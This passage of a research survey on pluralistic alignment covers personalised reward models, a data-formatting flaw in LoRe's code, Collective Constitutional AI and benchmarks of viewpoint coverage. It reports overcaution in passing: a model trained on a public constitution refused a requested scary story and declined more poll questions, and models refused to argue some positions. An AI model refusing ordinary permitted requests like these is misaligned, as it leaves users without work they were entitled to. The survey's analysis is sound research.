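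They tested whether this happens in PRISM by replacing the human choices with those of a language model that always favoured one value, for example by picking the more traditional answer. Training on these choices barely changed the behaviour of two language models. The researchers then asked a model to write four new candidate answers representing diverse values. After training on choices among these candidates, the models gave answers that fitted the target value better than the original models' answers about 70–90% of the time. Community Alignment uses candidates generated in this way.

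### Reward Basis Decomposition

The most informative test of low-rank reward models so far is by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

weights for person u = shared weights + deviation for person u

The weights can be negative. Setting all the deviations to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes.

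Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find personal preferences that they had planted. They first created 60 users with different likes and dislikes across ten concepts. They then divided PRISM's users into two groups and planted opposite preferences in the data. The table compares predictions from preferences fitted to everyone with predictions from preferences fitted to each person.

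| Data | Fitted to everyone | Fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with planted preferences | 57% | 88% |

On the original PRISM and Community Alignment data, the personal part of the model didn't measurably improve accuracy. The Community Alignment test used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model predicted about 67% of new choices, 3 percentage points more than the reward model it started from. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, within the random variation of 0.19. Limiting the analysis to people with at least 250 pairs didn't help, nor did removing the penalty that keeps deviations small.

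The method also did not help new users when Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part to 140 people and then learned deviations for 60 others.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared preferences only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five or ten comparisons, the deviations seem to have fitted chance patterns in people's choices.

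Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's published code that casts doubt on its reported results. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe reached 71% accuracy for new PRISM users, compared with 61% for a pooled reward model. But the code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation. Fixing the fault reduced accuracy in Eldagla and colleagues' replication from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the fault had affected the published figures.

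### Why did the personal part add nothing?

One possible explanation is that people in these datasets mostly want the same things, apart from random inconsistency. That may be true of many everyday requests, but it is unlikely to be true of all of them. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers written to express different values, and preferences varied widely within each country.

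Similar candidate answers could explain the result for PRISM, but they are a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, which was designed to avoid them. However, Eldagla and colleagues used only the English comparisons from Community Alignment, which left out about two thirds of the data and probably some of the differences between countries.

The planted preferences may also have been easier to find than real ones. A one-component model that allowed negative weights predicted 89% of the invented users' choices. Such a model can express only one ranking of answers and its reverse, so most of the planted disagreement must have lain along a single dimension. The groups planted in PRISM also had exactly opposite preferences. These checks show that the method can find two opposed groups, but not that it could find preferences on many independent issues.

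Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model represents a small minority. Suppose a fifth of users disagree with the majority on a topic that makes up 1% of comparisons. Predicting their choices on that topic perfectly would raise overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the random variation in the Community Alignment test. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently expressed individual preferences may exist. Their result is still strong evidence that current low-rank models add little on these datasets, and anyone claiming a benefit should run the same comparison.

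The reported gains from newer methods are modest. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that writes scoring criteria for each user, and reports average improvements over the previous best method of 2.8% for a smaller model and 2.0% for a larger one. It used PRISM and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. These gains could come from judging answers better in general rather than from representing minorities better. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) examines both its method's average accuracy and how consistently the method works across users. Consistency is closer to what a minority needs, but the users with the worst predictions may not share a view.

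### Too few comparisons and too many components

More components let a model represent more independent views, but they also make it easier for the model to memorise the training data. In the Community Alignment test, LoRe with one component was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the original reward model. With five or more, it was 3.2 points less accurate, although it fitted 99.5% of its training choices. Reward Basis Decomposition avoided this with stronger penalties and performed about equally well with 1 to 20 components, so these data don't indicate the right number.

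Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast with PAL. When they simulated users with two to six kinds of interests, accuracy approached 100% once the model had enough prototypes and enough comparisons per person. With too few comparisons, extra prototypes could make predictions worse. On real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving annotators strict instructions and selecting those who agreed with the researchers had removed much of the disagreement.

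Even a perfect set of components can't reveal a person's view on a topic that never came up in their comparisons if that view is unrelated to their other choices. Missing votes on Polis create the same problem. If a topic makes up 1% of comparisons, someone with 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, has an 83% chance of having none on it. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the chance is still 51%.

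Deliberately chosen questions would help more than random ones. A developer who suspects that a topic matters could ask every new user about it twice. Finding topics the developer doesn't suspect requires many different people. Barreto and colleagues also derive an error bound that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, is lowest when as many people as possible take part. This conflicts with the need for several choices from each person, so a dataset might combine a large group who answer a few questions with a smaller group who answer many.

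Test design can also exclude small minorities. In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used 8 or 10 existing reward models in place of users. To make the disagreements clearer, they excluded every pair on which two or fewer models dissented. With ten models, this removed every case in which a minority of 20% or less disagreed with the rest. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the experiment can't show how well it represents a minority of that size.

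### Privacy and interpretation

Linking choices to people creates a privacy risk. Barreto and colleagues need only an arbitrary number for each annotator, not a name, and point out that personal weights could be learned locally while the shared components are trained centrally. The weights can still be sensitive. In the example population, the sign of one weight would show whether someone belonged to the minority, which could be dangerous if the issue were religion or opposition to a government. Pairwise calibration avoids this risk because it never builds a profile of anyone, but that also means it can't be used to identify which views belong to the same person.

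Freedman notes that the components a low-rank model learns aren't inherently interpretable. If negative weights are allowed, a developer can mix the components and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction, so a label like "component 3" has no fixed meaning.

Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret their model's shared preferences by comparing them with concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they defined using example texts written by a language model. When a different language model wrote the examples, the old and new versions of the repetition concept had a similarity of −0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. The other five concepts they checked were more consistent, at 0.76 to 0.95.

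Clusters are easier to describe, because a developer can read the preferred answers for each one. But in the example population, an accurate description of the two clusters would mention only the first issue. A better check for either kind of model is its predictions for individual people on particular pairs of answers, since these don't depend on how the components are arranged. A low-rank model with enough components would predict that the same 20 people choose the minority's answer on both pairs about the third issue.

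## How do these choices affect a language model meant to reflect many views?

A developer who wants a language model to reflect many views must first decide what the model should do when people disagree. Pluralistic alignment means training AI systems to reflect or serve people with differing values, instead of one averaged set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. A different kind of compression damages each form most.

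### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 20% of that population holds a view, 20% of the model's answers express it.

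A missing axis does the most harm to the Overton form. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and clustering their replies as one way to find the reasonable answers. If a developer instead asked what each of Polis's four groups in the example population thinks about the third issue, all four answers would be the majority's view, and the model would never mention the minority's. An artificial camp would do less harm because it would mostly add a redundant view to the list.

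Artificial camps matter more for steering. In the bell-curve town, a model steered towards one of the two k-means camps would represent everyone in that camp with the same typical opinion, although many of them have views closer to those of people in the other camp.

Averaging is worst for the distributional form. An 80/20 split can remain in a pooled reward model's scores but almost disappear from the trained model's answers, as the earlier calculations showed. A missing axis doesn't affect the shares on a single question, because a developer can read those from the raw percentages.

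A model can match the percentage of people who give each answer and still underrepresent a minority. Suppose 20% of people hold the minority view on both questions about the third issue, and the model gives the minority answer to each question 20% of the time, independently. It would express the minority view on both questions in only 4% of conversations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore tests correlations between answers as well as the share of each answer. But it samples the answers separately and computes the correlations across demographic subgroups, so it would miss a minority spread evenly over those subgroups.

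Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a related example of two equally large groups that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%.

Chatbots have one advantage over maps because people usually ask them about one issue at a time. To answer a question about opening the library on Sundays, an Overton-pluralistic model needs the two views on the library, not all eight combinations of views on three issues. A developer who collects the range of views separately for each issue doesn't need to find camps.

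### From Polis votes to a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers every step from public votes to a trained model. The researchers worked mainly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. Their method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and its choices replace human judgments about harm.

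The study recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. It also screened out people who had not recently read about and discussed generative AI, since pilots without this filter had produced unusable data. Participants voted in a modified version of Polis, where they had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They cast 38,252 votes in total, or about 38 each.

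| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Statements from participants | 1,127 |
| After moderation | 275 |
| After selection by group-aware consensus | 95 distinct ideas |
| After merging and rewording | 75 principles |

Moderation removed more statements than any other step, and it didn't depend on any map or clustering. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they considered irrelevant. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

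Polis produced two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than the 1,002 people recruited, perhaps because Polis can count someone twice if they switch devices. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic already used. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the same training method would work for both. The lowest score among the statements they included was 0.723.

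With two groups, that score requires about 85% agreement in each if support is equal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority, but a bare majority would have fallen far short. If everyone had voted on a statement, the number of people needed to keep it out would have depended on where they were:

| Where the people who did not agree were | Number needed to keep a statement out |
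|---|---|
| All in the smaller group | 107 |
| Spread evenly over both groups | about 164 |
| All in the larger group | 197 |

A spread-out minority therefore had some power to block statements, but it needed about 50% more people than one concentrated in the smaller group. In the example population with two groups, the majority's statement on the third issue scores 0.62 and the minority's about 0.04, so neither would become a principle in the constitution. The model's behaviour on that issue would then depend on the rest of its training. If the minority had 10 members instead of 20, split evenly between the groups, the majority's statement would score 0.78 and become a principle.

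Some of the statements that Huang and colleagues left out had little support in any group, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as opening statements. Leaving both out keeps the constitution neutral between the two groups, but it also gives the model no guidance from the public on a question that people cared enough about to disagree on.

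### Merging and rewording

Huang and colleagues merged statements in which participants had made the same point, so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had written it down. They combined ten statements about objectivity and bias into four, and three about disabilities into one. By contrast, on a Polis map every additional statement gives an issue more variance. Polis calculated its map before the repeated statements were merged, but those that nearly everyone supported would have had little effect on it.

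The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Small changes like this can alter the meaning of what people voted for. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's existing constitution wrote the story. Participants may only have meant that the chatbot itself shouldn't frighten people.

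Other principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", are too vague to show what participants wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. The vote records only their agreement, so how the principle is applied depends on the language model.

### What the evaluations measured

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which makes it reasonable to attribute differences between them to the principles.

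| Test | Public constitution | Existing constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which work like chess ratings. A gap of 22 means that people preferred the second model about 53% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, which its principles mention.

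The most relevant test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The choice of constitution did not tilt the answers towards any part of that range. But the model trained on the public's principles matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, probably due to principles about staying unbiased. People who ask for an impartial chatbot may therefore get one whose answers look less like their own. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the model is meant to follow the public's wishes for it or to reproduce the public's opinions.

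None of these tests could show what happened to a crosscutting minority, because its members would be spread across the political range and comparing conservatives with liberals wouldn't single them out. The researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and ethical concerns. They also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

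Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed, based on an index that is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are tied. The median statement scored 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. But the index is calculated separately for each statement, so it can't show whether the same eighth of participants dissented each time or a different eighth did.

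The votes are public, so someone could look for people who dissented together, but participants voted on an average of only about 38 of the 275 statements. If Polis had shown statements at random, around 19 participants would have voted on both statements in a given pair, and about four of them would belong to a minority of 20%.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of clustering. That would take a third model, trained on the statements with the most overall agreement. People disagreed so little on most statements that these might have been nearly the same as the statements chosen using clusters.

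### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

A constitution combines people's views before training. Freedman proposes keeping them separate until the model answers, in a method called Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment:

1. Fit a low-rank model to many people's comparisons, which gives each person a reward model of their own.
2. For each request, have the language model write several candidate answers. A jury of the personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
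3. As values change, ask new people a small set of questions, learn their weights on the same components and add them to the pool of jurors.

The jury uses only rankings, so multiplying all of someone's scores by ten would give them no extra influence. Each juror's ranking is available, so the result can also be audited. In the example population, a random jury of 30 would include about six members of the minority. They would lose a vote on the third issue, but someone reading the ballots could see that the same six had dissented on related questions.

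That only works if the components include the issue. The third step keeps the components fixed, so a disagreement that emerges later and isn't a mix of the old ones would be another missing axis and couldn't appear in any juror's ranking.

Freedman's tests avoided this difficulty by supplying the components, six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. The annotators were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-picked values. The reward models fitted to their choices ranked 86–91% of answer pairs correctly. This shows that the software can recover people's weights when it already has the right components, but not that it could learn those components from real people. The previous section's tests of low-rank models on real data give reason to doubt that it could.

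Freedman drew juries of 30 at random, 200 times, and compared four voting rules. Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but juries mixing the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries did so for only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, mixed juries usually chose the answer that 16th-century juries preferred when the rule was based on first choices, as two of the four were. Under Borda counting and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, they usually chose the answer that 20th-century juries preferred. They did not usually choose the 21st-century juries' answer under any rule, although a third of the jurors came from that century.

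A likely explanation is that the 16th-century jurors ranked the answers most alike and so split their first choices least. Even when everyone's preferences stay separate until the end, the voting rule can still decide whose view prevails.

Freedman also works out how far a jury can lag behind a changing population. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury keeps everyone recruited in the last ω periods, the lag is at most

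(ω − 1) × δ / 2

If the yearly change is at most 0.02 on Freedman's scale, a jury that covers ten years would lag by no more than 0.09. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves fewer jurors, which makes the sample less reliable.

### Whose views do current models reflect?

Each form of pluralism needs its own test. For the Overton form, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 people, representative of the United States, about 60 questions and eight models. A view counts as covered if the people who hold it feel well represented by the model's response:

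coverage = number of views covered / number of views held

The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, so they left most views uncovered. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, though newer models have since overtaken it in general ability.

This test relies on clustering, because the views it counts are opinion clusters derived from the study, according to the project page for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. If a response covers two of five clusters, it scores 0.4. Splitting one of the covered clusters in two would raise the score to 0.5, although neither the response nor anyone's opinion has changed. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses k-means as one way of identifying the perspectives that a model should cover. A minority that the clustering misses can therefore be missing from both the model and the test. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026)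 avoids predefined categories by comparing models' outputs with individual people's responses.

The newest results on steering depend on what researchers measure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) checked whether models got the direction right for 382 differences between groups in recent opinion surveys.

| Model | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Model built for this task | 84.3% |
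| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 79.3–82.9% |
| Statistical model using demographics | 76.8% |

The two Claude models predicted exactly the national figure for 14–20% of the differences, which the study counted as half right. Rounding may explain some of this, because the models answered in whole percentages. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87–88% of the time.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) is much less encouraging. Replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real opinions. Results were weakest for race. Both studies' results can hold, because they used different models and prompts, and because getting the direction of a difference right is easier than getting its size right. Neither study covers minorities defined by a shared opinion instead of a demographic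 trait.

There is little evidence yet that pluralistic training improves these results. The model built for the European study did slightly better than the general-purpose Claude models, but the difference could be due to chance, and it was less accurate than they were on new questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to present several perspectives in one response. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work up to October 2026 and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism for whole populations, but none for subgroups.

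The available data are part of the problem. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that Community Alignment has no political prompts. PRISM can't show how opposing groups rate the same answer, because no two participants rated the same one.

### Other reasons for missing views

A finished model can leave out a view for reasons unrelated to averages or clusters, such as how participants were recruited. The screening for *Collective Constitutional AI* excluded people who had paid little attention to generative AI, at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. Better aggregation can't recover the opinions of people who never voted, though nobody has measured how those opinions would have changed the constitution.

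Prompts also affect how many views a model covers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that the same models covered fewer views when a user had revealed their own belief than when they had not, so the loss occurred during the conversation.

Later training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from those of people in the United States, both before and after alignment, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical.

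| Model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

These models are old, and it is unclear whether the two versions of GPT-3 are the same model before and after alignment. Alignment also includes several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change came from averaging people's preferences. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more favourable explanation for a similar loss of variety in open-ended answers. It found that alignment mostly removed irrelevant or unhelpful content and combined several of the original model's answers into one longer response. A model's answers can therefore vary less even as each one covers more views.

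Models may also refuse to express some positions. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested took left-liberal positions by default and were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian ones. The range of positions Llama models would present widened from Llama 2 to Llama 4. Because these results describe finished models, they can't separate the effect of human comparisons from that of training texts or safety rules.

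### When a model has to give one answer

Some loss is unavoidable when a system has to act. A model that moderates a forum, for example, must either remove a post or leave it up, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation is useful in such cases. In the example population, no fixed set of answers to the eleven statements can match more than 55% of people's votes. A developer whose model gives everyone the same answers cannot exceed that limit by collecting or analysing the votes more carefully.

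The three forms of pluralism can also conflict. On the third issue, an Overton-pluralistic model would include the minority's view in every answer, while a distributional one would include it in only a fifth of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always satisfy all three definitions, and they note that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Presenting every view risks false balance, but stating how much support each view has could reduce that risk.

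Revel and Pénigaud would add that no neutral summary exists for a developer to aim at. But a developer who needs a single answer can still preserve the disagreement behind it. Freedman's method gives one answer and keeps every juror's ranking. A constitution keeps less, because people vote on its principles one at a time. One of the 75 principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* favours answering "without filter", and another favours the least harmful response. When the two conflict, the language model makes a trade-off that none of the participants voted on.
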